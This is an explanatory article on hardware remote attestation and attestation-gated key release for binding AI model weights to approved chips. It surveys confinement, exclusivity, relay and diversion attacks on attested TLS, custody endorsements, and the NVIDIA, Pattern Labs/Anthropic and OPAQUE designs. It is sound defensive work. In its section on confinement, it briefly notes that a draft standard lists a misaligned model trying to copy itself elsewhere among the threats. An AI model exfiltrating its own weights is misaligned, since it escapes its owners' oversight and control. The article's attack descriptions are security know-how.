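# Remote attestation and chip-bound AI models: can hardware guarantee that a model's weights never leave a given chip?

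## What would it mean for a model never to leave a chip?

Remote attestation and chip-bound storage are hardware techniques for controlling where an artificial intelligence (AI) model can run. In remote attestation, a piece of hardware signs a statement of what device it is and what software it has loaded, which someone far away can check. Chip-bound storage keeps a model usable only inside one identified chip or one sealed module of chips. Together they would let a company send its model to a computer it does not own, with good reason to think that nobody there can take a copy. Parts of this are already on sale, while others exist only as designs. The strongest guarantee would be that the model exists in this chip and nowhere else, but no chip can establish that on its own.

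### Why a stolen model stays stolen

The models in question are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers that holds nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

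Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and for many AI companies the weights are the whole product. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that a competitor could serve a stolen model to its own customers at negligible extra cost. Theft is also a safety risk. The weights store what a model has learned about refusing dangerous requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fairly small number of further training examples can remove those refusals and leave the model's abilities intact.

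Once a model's weights leak, nobody can recall the copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Legal take-down requests help a little. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well these requests work. A data centre company can at least receive a request, but a foreign intelligence service running the model on its own machines will ignore it.

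A model's weights are much easier to lock up than the know-how behind it, because they are a discrete digital object that runs to terabytes for the largest models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that know-how can escape through a conversation or a glance at a screen. An owner can gather the weights onto a few guarded machines, and binding them to a chip is the most extreme form of that approach.

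### Why ordinary encryption stops short

AI companies can already encrypt weights on disk and on the network, and an encrypted file is useless without its key. But an ordinary processor does its arithmetic on the unencrypted numbers, so a server must decrypt the weights before it can answer questions. It fetches the encrypted file and the key, recovers the plaintext (unencrypted) weights, and loads them into the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. The GPU reads them repeatedly as it produces text.

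The plaintext weights sit in memory for as long as the service runs. According to *CloakLM*, the same weights stay in place across millions of requests, often on rented chips in shared data centres. Anyone who controls such a server's operating system can normally read its memory. Sometimes an attacker needs less access than that. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2024, which let one program on a machine read GPU memory belonging to another, possibly including weights.

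Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. The TEE encrypts its memory and restricts what can pass in and out. The TEE and all the chip's later proofs depend on a root of trust, which consists of a secret key and some fixed logic in the chip. An attacker who extracts that key can sign false statements that appear to come from the chip, and no higher-level check will detect the forgery.

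### Who is protecting what from whom

The arrangement involves four parties. The model owner owns the weights and is usually the company that trained them. The operator runs the hardware and may be a cloud provider or a company, such as a bank, that wants the model in its own server room. The user sends the prompts. The verifier checks the attestation and decides whether to accept it, and may be software belonging to the owner or the user, or an outside body.

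The owner mainly fears the operator, whose administrators control the machine and have physical access to it. If one company is both owner and operator, the main threat is its own staff. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

Operators have their own concerns, which get less attention. An operator cannot look inside a sealed workload on its premises when something goes wrong, which is why Gekker and colleagues list incident response among the practical obstacles. An operator may also be reluctant to open its infrastructure to an AI company that competes with it.

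Users may distrust both the AI company and the cloud provider. A hospital's prompts may contain patient records, and it may want proof that employees of neither company can read them. It may also want proof that the answer came from the model it is paying for and not a cheaper one. The verifier risks being fooled, for instance by a valid signature from a device that someone has physically opened.

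### Three promises in one phrase

"Never leaves the chip" sounds like a single promise. It contains at least three, and they can fail separately.

**Confinement** means that plaintext weights never leave the chip or module. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, describes how this works in an AI chip. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only internally and encrypts everything again before the host computer can read it. Confinement applies no matter who is trying to extract the weights, including the model itself. The draft's list of threats includes a misaligned model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

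Every answer a model gives reveals a little about its weights, because the answer depends on them. A model that answers questions therefore cannot keep all information about its weights on the chip, and the practical question is how much has to escape before it matters. RAND noted that models often still work decently when each weight is cut down to 4 bits, so a thief can do without the full precision. Many models are also mixtures of specialised parts, and RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It thought one per cent probably would not, but warned that this last judgement could change.

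It therefore suggested capping total output at under 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, as one option for machines on which researchers run their own code. One of its examples is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, and copying out a quarter of it would take about 71.

**Exclusivity** means that no other usable copy of the weights exists anywhere. A chip can maintain confinement without exclusivity. Suppose a company trains a model on its own cluster and then loads it into a sealed chip at a hospital abroad, where nobody ever sees a plaintext weight. The training cluster still holds the original, a backup system holds a version from the week before, and a researcher has forgotten about a copy made for an experiment. A sensible thief would target the researcher's copy instead of the chip.

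RAND lists leftover training files and copies that researchers have forgotten among the ways that weights get stolen, and says that an extra, less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive security system. Its recommendations for a fairly high level of protection still allow separate copies for training, research and production, but they limit the number by requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy.

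Rules like that bind people, and a chip cannot enforce them from a distance. An attestation can describe only the device that signed it, not a disk in another country. If the owner says it has deleted every other copy, the verifier has to take the owner's word or find other evidence.

**Authorised use** means that the model runs only for the people and purposes its owner has approved. If thieves steal the hospital's whole machine and plug it in somewhere else, the weights are still inside the chip and no new copy has been made. But the thieves can run the model unless the device blocks unauthorised users.

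Cryptographers have studied a similar problem. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) examines methods for publishing weights in an altered form, including one that deliberately makes the model up to about eight times slower for anyone without permission. The paper defines one security property for preventing an attacker from recovering the original weights and a stronger one for preventing efficient use of the altered weights. A method that meets only the weaker property is still open to practical attacks, because an attacker may not need the original weights to use the model efficiently.

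Which guarantee matters most depends on who wants it. An owner that rents out a model can do without exclusivity, because it owns the other copies. A government that wants assurance that a dangerous model runs in only one place needs exclusivity above all, and that is the guarantee hardware is least able to provide.

### Why attestation and confinement need each other

Attestation describes a device at one moment and does not stop anyone from copying the weights later. For example, a server could correctly report at 9:00 that it is running the approved software, but if its memory is unprotected, an administrator could still copy the weights at 9:05.

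Confinement without attestation fails in a different way, because the owner cannot check what the machine is before handing over the weights. The operator may be right that it is a sealed device of the approved type, but an ordinary computer imitating one could send the same replies over a network.

In the combined scheme, the owner must send nothing usable until the device has passed attestation, and then releases the weights, or the key that decrypts them, to that device alone. Attestation checks the device at a single moment, so isolation must ensure that what it established stays true over the following months. A weakness in either attestation or isolation undermines the protection the other provides.

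### Safe against which attacker?

A claim that weights cannot leave a chip should specify the attacker, because a defense that stops one attacker may not stop another with more resources. RAND's 2024 study provides a common scale of five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number. OC1 is roughly one person with some professional skill, several days and $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 covers ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and also insiders, who have less money but already have access. OC4 is about 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and the backing of a state, and the leading countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 is 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, years to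 spend and up to $1 billion, and the most capable states reserve such operations for a handful of targets. Even SL5 means only that a system could plausibly stop most OC5 attacks.

The levels grade a whole organisation, including its guards and staff vetting. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, so even a flawless chip would meet only part of the requirement. RAND recommended confidential computing for SL4, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against top-priority operations by highly capable states.

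The task force behind the draft standard wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips fall short of SL5's requirements, partly because commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. This omission matters when a chip has to protect weights in a building that someone else controls. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also includes anti-tamper hardware and the prevention of model theft in its list.

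### Three ways to build it

With encrypted release, which uses GPUs that companies can buy now, the owner distributes encrypted weights and gives the key only to a chip that has passed attestation. A secure weight module, which is still a proposal, would be a purpose-built, tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, runs the model and allows little beyond sending prompts and receiving answers. A hardwired model has its weights fixed in the chip's physical layout during manufacture.

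*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) also sorts the field into three approaches, from software-based protection to permanent binding, but its middle approach is different. It uses the tiny physical irregularities of an individual chip as a fingerprint, so that the weights can circulate freely but compute correctly only on the matching chip. The fingerprint in effect serves as a key, so this design is closely related to encrypted release. A secure weight module restricts its operator more than either of these designs, because it has no general-purpose software through which anyone could request the weights.

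## How does a chip prove to a distant party what it is and what it is running?

Remote attestation relies on a digital signature to tell a genuine chip from an ordinary computer imitating one. Only the holder of a private key can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the private key exists only inside one genuine chip, a valid signature must have come from that chip. How much the owner can conclude then depends on what the chip signed.

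### From the factory to the signed report

The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip at the factory. NVIDIA, for example, fuses one into each Blackwell-generation GPU and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. CPUs usually sign with a second key derived from a built-in secret (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. A chain of these certificates leads back to a root certificate that the manufacturer publishes.

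When the machine starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. Fixed code in the chip measures the first piece of firmware, that firmware measures the next piece, and so on upwards. The hardware keeps a running value M:

M(new) = H( M(old) ‖ H(next piece) )

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add entries to M but cannot set it directly. If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, the firmware records the false loader's hash before running it. The false loader can then add more entries, but it would have to break the hash function to return M to the approved value. When the TEE holds a whole virtual machine, the processor measures the machine's initial contents in much the same way.

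The verifier now sends a challenge N, a random number that it has never used before. Software inside the TEE creates a fresh pair of keys for this one connection, keeps the private half, and passes the challenge and the public half K to the chip. The chip returns a report R:

R = Sign( M ‖ N ‖ K )

Real reports also carry firmware version numbers and, on some chips, an identifier of the individual processor. The hardware fills in M itself, but the software writes N and K into a free field. AMD's firmware signs whatever is in that field without interpreting it, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. A signature over K therefore shows only that the measured software requested it. The verifier has to know from M that this software submits only keys it generated.

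The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root, and looks up whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them. It confirms that N is the number it just sent and that K is the key on the connection it is using. It compares M with a list of approved values. Then it must judge whether the firmware version is acceptable. According to Intel's *Software Guard Extensions Data Center Attestation Primitives for Windows OS Release Notes* (2026), the company's checking software returns a date, a list of relevant security advisories and a status for the machine's patch level. A strict verifier would reject any machine with an open advisory, but it might then have few machines to use in the weeks after a new flaw becomes public.

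### What fails when a part is missing

The verifier checks the certificate chain because anyone can generate a key and sign with it. It also checks for revocation, since a chip whose key the manufacturer knows to be compromised would otherwise pass.

If the verifier ignores M, a genuine chip will pass even when it is running a program that copies out the weights. Sardar and colleagues list a recent, similar mistake. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems, a German company that sells software for running applications in TEEs, published a critical advisory about its product Contrast. The policies that Contrast generated automatically failed to detect some substitutions of one software image for another.

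Without N, an old report can pass for a new one. An operator could save a report made while the machine was running approved software and present it months later. If the session key from that time has leaked, the verifier cannot detect the reuse.

Leaving out K allows a relay attack. The operator puts an ordinary computer on the line, forwards the owner's challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere, and passes the genuine report back. The report is true, but the owner's connection ends at the ordinary computer, which receives whatever the owner sends next. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of this. Products still make this mistake. Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs, accepted reports from AMD machines whose free field was empty or missing, according to the title of an August 2026 advisory.

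The checking software can also have bugs. In the same month, Intel (2026) disclosed a high-severity flaw in its verification library that could undermine the integrity of the measurement.

### Checking a CPU and a GPU together

A GPU depends on a CPU to load the model onto it and send it work. On current NVIDIA systems, the key that decrypts the weights goes to a confidential virtual machine, a CPU TEE that holds an entire virtual computer. A report from the GPU alone would not describe the virtual machine that receives the key.

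NVIDIA therefore combines the GPU's hardware report with measurements from the CPU, which must use either Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines (TDX) or AMD's (SEV-SNP). NVIDIA's online Remote Attestation Service compares both with a manifest of known good values. If everything matches, the owner can send its secrets. The GPU report and CPU measurements must come from the same machine. Otherwise an operator could present a sound CPU from one machine and a sound GPU from another, then do the work on a GPU with its protection switched off.

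The chip makers thus also run much of the checking. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security firm CENSUS evaluated early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using open-source tools alongside Intel's verification service for the CPU and NVIDIA's for the GPU. An owner has to trust the manufacturer in any case, because the manufacturer made the key. Relying on the manufacturer's online service also requires trusting that nobody has tampered with the service or its list of approved values. An owner can avoid some of this by acting as its own verifier, which Sakurai notes is permissible, but must then maintain the reference values and revocation lists itself.

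Cloud companies sometimes add another layer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how this works on Microsoft's Azure. The Intel hardware measures Microsoft software that sits beneath the customer's operating system, and that software reports what the customer's system loaded. The chip's signature therefore covers Microsoft's code directly but the customer's code only indirectly.

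### What a valid report leaves open

A matching measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If an approved inference server has a bug that leaks memory, its report is still valid, because the buggy version is the one that was approved. Outsiders also often cannot inspect what they are approving. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines start from and signs the measurements, but the Ritual engineer points out that Google does not publish the source code, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the firmware and compare it with the published version.

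The list of approved values may not cover all the code that runs in a virtual machine. The host computer gives the virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these tables can contain instructions that the guest operating system executes with access to all of the virtual machine's memory, including encrypted pages. Edgeless Systems reproduced an attack through such tables on an AMD machine. According to the same essay, Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for them.

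A report also doesn't cover what happens after attestation, which NVIDIA says is typically a one-time event at startup. Researchers at ETH Zurich exploited this gap on AMD processors by switching a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation. The host could then decrypt the virtual machine's memory without the virtual machine detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has since issued firmware updates. Repeating the attestation every few minutes would shorten the time a change like this could go undetected, but only if the change shows up in a new report.

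A verifier also cannot tell from a signature whether someone other than the chip made it. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged reports on Intel's TDX with a small device on the memory bus (*DDRop*, September 2026). Sakurai writes that CPU makers know the signing key or the secret it is derived from, and the Ritual engineer speculates that a government could order a maker to hand over such keys. Neither offers evidence that this has happened.

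The session key K may also be guessable if it is generated from poor random numbers. Software inside the virtual machine normally generates it. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They do not show that this flaw made anyone's session keys guessable, but the chip would still have signed such a key.

### When the connection goes to a different machine

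Most systems deliver the attestation report over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server presents a certificate for its name. Attested TLS adds the attestation report, which tells the client what software the server is running. Two related lines of research have found that common ways of doing this do not tie the report firmly to the connection. Press coverage in July 2026, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), treated the two lines of research as one.

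The earlier work, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), examines diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, both of which send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate. A browser uses that certificate to check that it has reached its bank and not some other site. Without it, the client can verify only that it has reached approved software on a genuine chip, and any other genuine chip running that software would pass the same check. An attacker who controls the network can therefore redirect the connection to such a machine in their own laboratory without forging anything.

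The later work, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), looks for relays in a version where the diversion problem is already fixed. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. It tests seven choices for the free field in the report, all in designs that send the report during the handshake.

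| Contents of the free field | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce (a random number in its opening message) | Meta's system, as of July 2026 |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce from the client | – |
| 3. An early exporter (a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message) | – |
| 4. The server's public key | – |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
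| 6. Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry reference implementation, Meta's updated specification |
| 7. Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier version of the draft standard |

All seven failed to guarantee that whenever a client and a server each link the same evidence to a key, the two keys are equal. TLS produces several secrets in turn, and the guarantee can hold for some and not for others. The two sides first compute a shared secret, then derive a handshake key from their opening messages, and finally derive an application key from the whole exchange up to the server's closing message. Only the application key protects the data the client wants to send, such as the decryption key for a model's weights. The paper concludes that evidence sent during the handshake can be linked to the handshake key at best, because it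 cannot cover the later messages that the application key depends on.

How easily an attacker can exploit this depends on what the report contains. If it contains only the client's TLS nonce, the attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine machine and returns the resulting evidence. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. That key might leak through a bug, or another program might already have it because that program supplied it at runtime. The vulnerability record for Cocos AI, *CVE-2026-33697*, describes this second case.

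Sources disagree on whether that condition makes the flaw minor. Sakurai argues that a relay against designs that include the server's key requires a physical attack, but this assumes that a TEE should not have to handle ordinary software bugs. An owner of valuable weights can hardly ignore such bugs, and one reason to tie evidence to the application key is to limit the damage from losing a single private key. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), written for Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software, attributes the flaw to how evidence is bound to a connection and considers the hardware root of trust intact. The published attacks support that reading, but an intact root of trust would not protect an owner who had already sent the key to the wrong machine.

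Such a theft could be hard to notice. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses the term "endpoint-substitution relay" for both diversion and relay. In these attacks, the client gives its secret to a receiver that the attacker can read, while the genuine service keeps producing the expected results.

The record for Cocos AI covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues told the first vendor about the flaw in October 2025, and the record appeared in March 2026. That July, the maintainers of the reference implementation, a project of the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, archived it, and the people who wrote the draft standard withdrew it. Privasys, another affected vendor, moved two of its libraries to a different design in September. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues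 still list Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. SC Media identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, now has a working group on the problem, called SEAT. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group with formal analysis written into its charter. He and his colleagues favour post-handshake attestation, in which the two sides set up an ordinary TLS connection, certificate included, before the client asks for evidence. That evidence can then include a value that depends on the finished session. A competing draft keeps evidence in the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the handshake evidence still contains no shared secret, and that if the second round is sufficient, the first adds unnecessary complexity.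 The group has not settled on a standard.

### Proving that it is this chip, and who holds it

Even over a sound connection, an ordinary attestation policy accepts any genuine chip of the right type running the right software. To bind weights to one chip, the verifier must also check that chip's identifier. Server CPUs have identifiers, which the verifier can read from the report or the manufacturer's certificate and compare with the one it expects. But an identifier does not show whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench. The Ritual engineer gives the example of running Google's published firmware on an Intel machine in a basement. The report would look exactly like one from Google's data centre, because nothing in it carries Google's signature.

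Custody endorsement supplies that missing signature. In Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), the operator or someone acting for it signs a statement that the machine with a certain identifier belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out the format. The verifier compares the identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence and, if they match, passes on the owner's name. It must not accept or reject the machine because of the name, so whoever relies on the result needs a policy about which owners to trust.

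Each endorsement has an expiry date, which Intel's tool sets five years ahead by default. The format has no way to cancel a single endorsement early. If an operator sells a server in its second year, the old endorsement remains valid for three more, unless someone revokes the issuer's certificate or performs a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier. Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset whenever ownership changes.

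POE has shipped as software, but operators still have to issue the endorsements. Benny_Intel announced the first version of the generator in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's support forum. That version could extract identifiers but not yet sign endorsements. The format draft from July 2026 describes a generator that produces complete endorsements, and in September Sakurai wrote that Intel ships POE as part of its attestation software. Earlier in 2026, the Ritual engineer found no endorsements for Google's standard confidential virtual machines, or from the hosting companies OVH and OpenMetal. It is unclear whether any operator has started issuing them since.

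Amazon and Microsoft build their own signatures into their clouds' attestation. AMD can issue a cloud company with a signing key that marks reports as coming from that company's machines, though it appears to reserve this for registered cloud providers. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation sign the identifiers of its Intel, AMD or Arm processors and withdraw a signature at any time. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The Proof of Cloud project sends human witnesses to confirm which company controls a machine. This helps when the operator will not sign anything, but doing it for every processor is slow.

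Endorsements also limit the damage from a stolen signing key. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the identifier of the chip it came from, so a forger who extracts one chip's key can impersonate only that chip. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip can be fooled by a key stolen from any of them, so accepting only endorsed chips limits the risk to keys stolen from those chips.

All this assumes that the endorser is trustworthy. That assumption suits a company renting machines from a large cloud provider, but it helps much less when the owner's weights sit in a customer's server room. If the customer is a hospital, it can truthfully sign that the server belongs to it, but its administrators are the people the owner of the weights is worried about. The owner could record the chip's identifier before delivering the machine. It would then know which chip it is communicating with,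 but not what anyone has done to the chip since delivery.

Participants in the SEAT group have asked how a verifier obtains the legitimate identifiers in the first place. POE, AMD's cloud keys and TEE Anchor also identify the CPU but not the GPU, whose memory holds most of a running model's weights. An owner that wants to tie the weights to one GPU would also have to record that GPU's public key and check that the GPU is attached to the CPU identified in the endorsement.

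## How are encrypted weights released only to approved chips today?

A key server gives out the decryption key for the weights only to machines that pass attestation and meet the owner's conditions, a method called attestation-gated key release. The hardware is already in commercial use. For example, Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's confidential computing to protect proprietary weights on companies' own premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

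### From the owner's server to the GPU

Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a bank's servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a guide to self-hosted machines last updated in June 2026, describes the steps for releasing encrypted weights to approved chips. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the cryptographic details.

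The owner generates a random key D and encrypts the weights W with it. It then encrypts D with a second key, S, which stays in the key server:

C = Enc(D, W)

D* = Enc(S, D)

This two-layer arrangement is called envelope encryption. The encrypted weights C and the encrypted key D* can be stored on an ordinary disk, because nobody can decrypt either without the key server. The owner also builds and signs the software image that will run the model, and writes a policy listing the acceptable measurements and hardware.

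The bank's administrators configure the host computer, switch the GPU into confidential mode and start the owner's image as a confidential virtual machine. The image must contain no secrets, because anyone who has a copy can inspect its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the image as a generic loader that can run many models once it has the right key.

Next comes attestation of the CPU, the GPU and the virtual machine's software. Besides the usual checks, NVIDIA's verifier rejects machines with disabled security features or a GPU in an unapproved state. If everything passes, the key server recovers D and encrypts it with K, the session's public key from the signed report:

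E = Enc(K, D)

Only the virtual machine holds the private half of K, so an attacker who relays its report cannot read the message they receive. NVIDIA describes this step in its flow as release over a secure channel. The release is safe only if the channel ends at the machine that produced the report, which several of the TLS designs failed to guarantee.

The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in its own memory. The CPU encrypts that memory with a key unique to the virtual machine, so the host computer can read only ciphertext while the software inside the virtual machine works with plaintext. The weights still have to reach the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. At startup, the driver in the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they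 derive session keys. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again with one of these keys and places them in ordinary memory that the GPU can read. The GPU decrypts them on arrival and keeps them in its own memory while the service runs.

| Stage | Where plaintext weights exist |
|---|---|
| Before encryption | The owner's own systems |
| On the bank's disk | Nowhere on the bank's machines |
| During attestation and key release | Nowhere on the bank's machines |
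| After the virtual machine decrypts them | Inside the CPU's protected environment |
| On the way to the GPU | Only at the two ends of the link |
| While the model answers questions | GPU memory and the GPU's processing cores |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a shorter route, in which the GPU itself obtains the key and the CPU only passes along data that it cannot read. Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, advertises a similar system in which the weights are readable only in GPU memory and never appear in the server's main memory. That would remove one place where the weights exist in plaintext. On the H100 system that Gu and colleagues studied, however, the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU. It also has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who took over the virtual machine could undermine the GPU's protection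 too.

### Who controls the key server?

An attacker who can change the key server's policy can get the weights without attacking a chip. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an owner keeps its keys in Amazon's cloud key service. Someone who compromises the owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the policy to give themselves access and decrypt the weights. A cloud company that runs the key service could also bypass the policy.

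The owner can avoid this by running its own key server, but it must then protect the keys and check attestation reports correctly, which the paper describes as a difficult engineering task. A third option is to run the key server inside the TEE, so that the key originates there and never leaves. The paper interprets RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 to mean, in effect, that the key server must run this way. This is hard on some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage of their own, so the key might have to stay in the encrypted memory of a machine that is never switched off.

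In NVIDIA's guide, the owner uploads its keys to a key server on the customer's premises. If the bank's administrators controlled that server, they could release the key to themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the owner loses its assurance whenever another party controls the key server and only software policies restrict that party. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns key release to a separate authority, which by default does not administer the host or the virtual machine. It also lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not cover. A deployment at the bank therefore needs someone other than the bank to run the key server, even if the server is in the bank's building.

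The owner also has to keep the policy up to date. If it finds a serious flaw in version 1 of its software and ships version 2, but leaves version 1 on the approved list, an attacker can run version 1, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" (an enclave is another word for a TEE). They recommend logging every key release, and for especially risky models they suggest keeping the key server offline until a machine needs it. Even with these precautions, the bank can keep its encrypted copy of the weights indefinitely and could decrypt it if the key leaked years later.

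### A design in which nobody trusts anybody

*Confidential Inference Systems* assumes the attacker has complete control of everything outside the TEE, including the host computer, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the others as possible attackers. A system can protect the weights, the prompts or both, and each of these goals needs its own design.

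This mutual suspicion complicates producing the loader software, which handles everyone's secrets in plaintext, so whoever writes it could make it leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code. The parties must also check that the running program was built from that code. With a reproducible build, each party compiles the source separately and should get an identical file, whose measurement it can compare with the one in the attestation report. If a reproducible build is impossible, the parties can use software tools to compare the finished program with its source.

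NVIDIA's guide is less strict. It says the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code, and can instead agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules. It reserves source review and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance, especially where code handles customers' data. The looser requirements suit the owner of the weights, who builds the image in NVIDIA's arrangement. The bank takes more of a risk, because NVIDIA says its protection doesn't cover a malicious image from the model provider.

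Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the risks that come with the chips and other components from those that the system's builders introduce. Builders can do little about a flaw in a processor except patch it promptly, but they can avoid leaving the TEE in debug mode, allowing it unnecessary network connections or installing software it doesn't need. One of their warnings is specific to AI. A cipher can safely encrypt only so much data with one key, and model weights are large enough to make that limit a practical concern.

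Self-hosted deployments are most vulnerable to physical attacks. RAND's SL4 and SL5 security levels require protection against them. NVIDIA's guide excludes both physical attacks and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use), even though it is meant for a customer's own server room, where the operator can open the machine.

The design paper also covers only inference, the stage at which a finished model answers prompts. But for the most dangerous models, it suggests either training the model inside a TEE from the start or destroying the plaintext copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready. Either step would bring the owner closer to exclusivity, but the bank's hardware could not confirm that the owner had taken it.

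### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE was promoting the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for the conditions under which weights are released. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. WCM's key exchange closely resembles the one above. A key broker issues a single-use challenge, checks evidence from the CPU and, if the policy requires it, from the GPU, and then seals the decryption key to the session.

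WCM's main addition is a signed manifest that accompanies the model. It identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that signatures alone are not enough, because anyone can write a manifest and sign it with their own keys. The key-release service must therefore be configured in advance to accept a specific manifest.

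WCM also makes permission expire. The software running the model must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and wipe its key. This reduces the problem of attestation being a single check at startup. But the software enforcing the rule runs on the customer's hardware and needs a suitable clock to detect when its permission has lapsed. Siddique also cautions that a status change in the Python code does not establish that the machine has erased the key from memory.

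OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The matching builds are evidence that others can reproduce the software, but not that the hardware protects the weights.

The public test suite contains 91 tests in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. All 91 passed in Siddique's run. However, the tests use synthetic certificates instead of the manufacturers' real ones and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. They could therefore miss a mistake in how the broker checks a genuine NVIDIA certificate.

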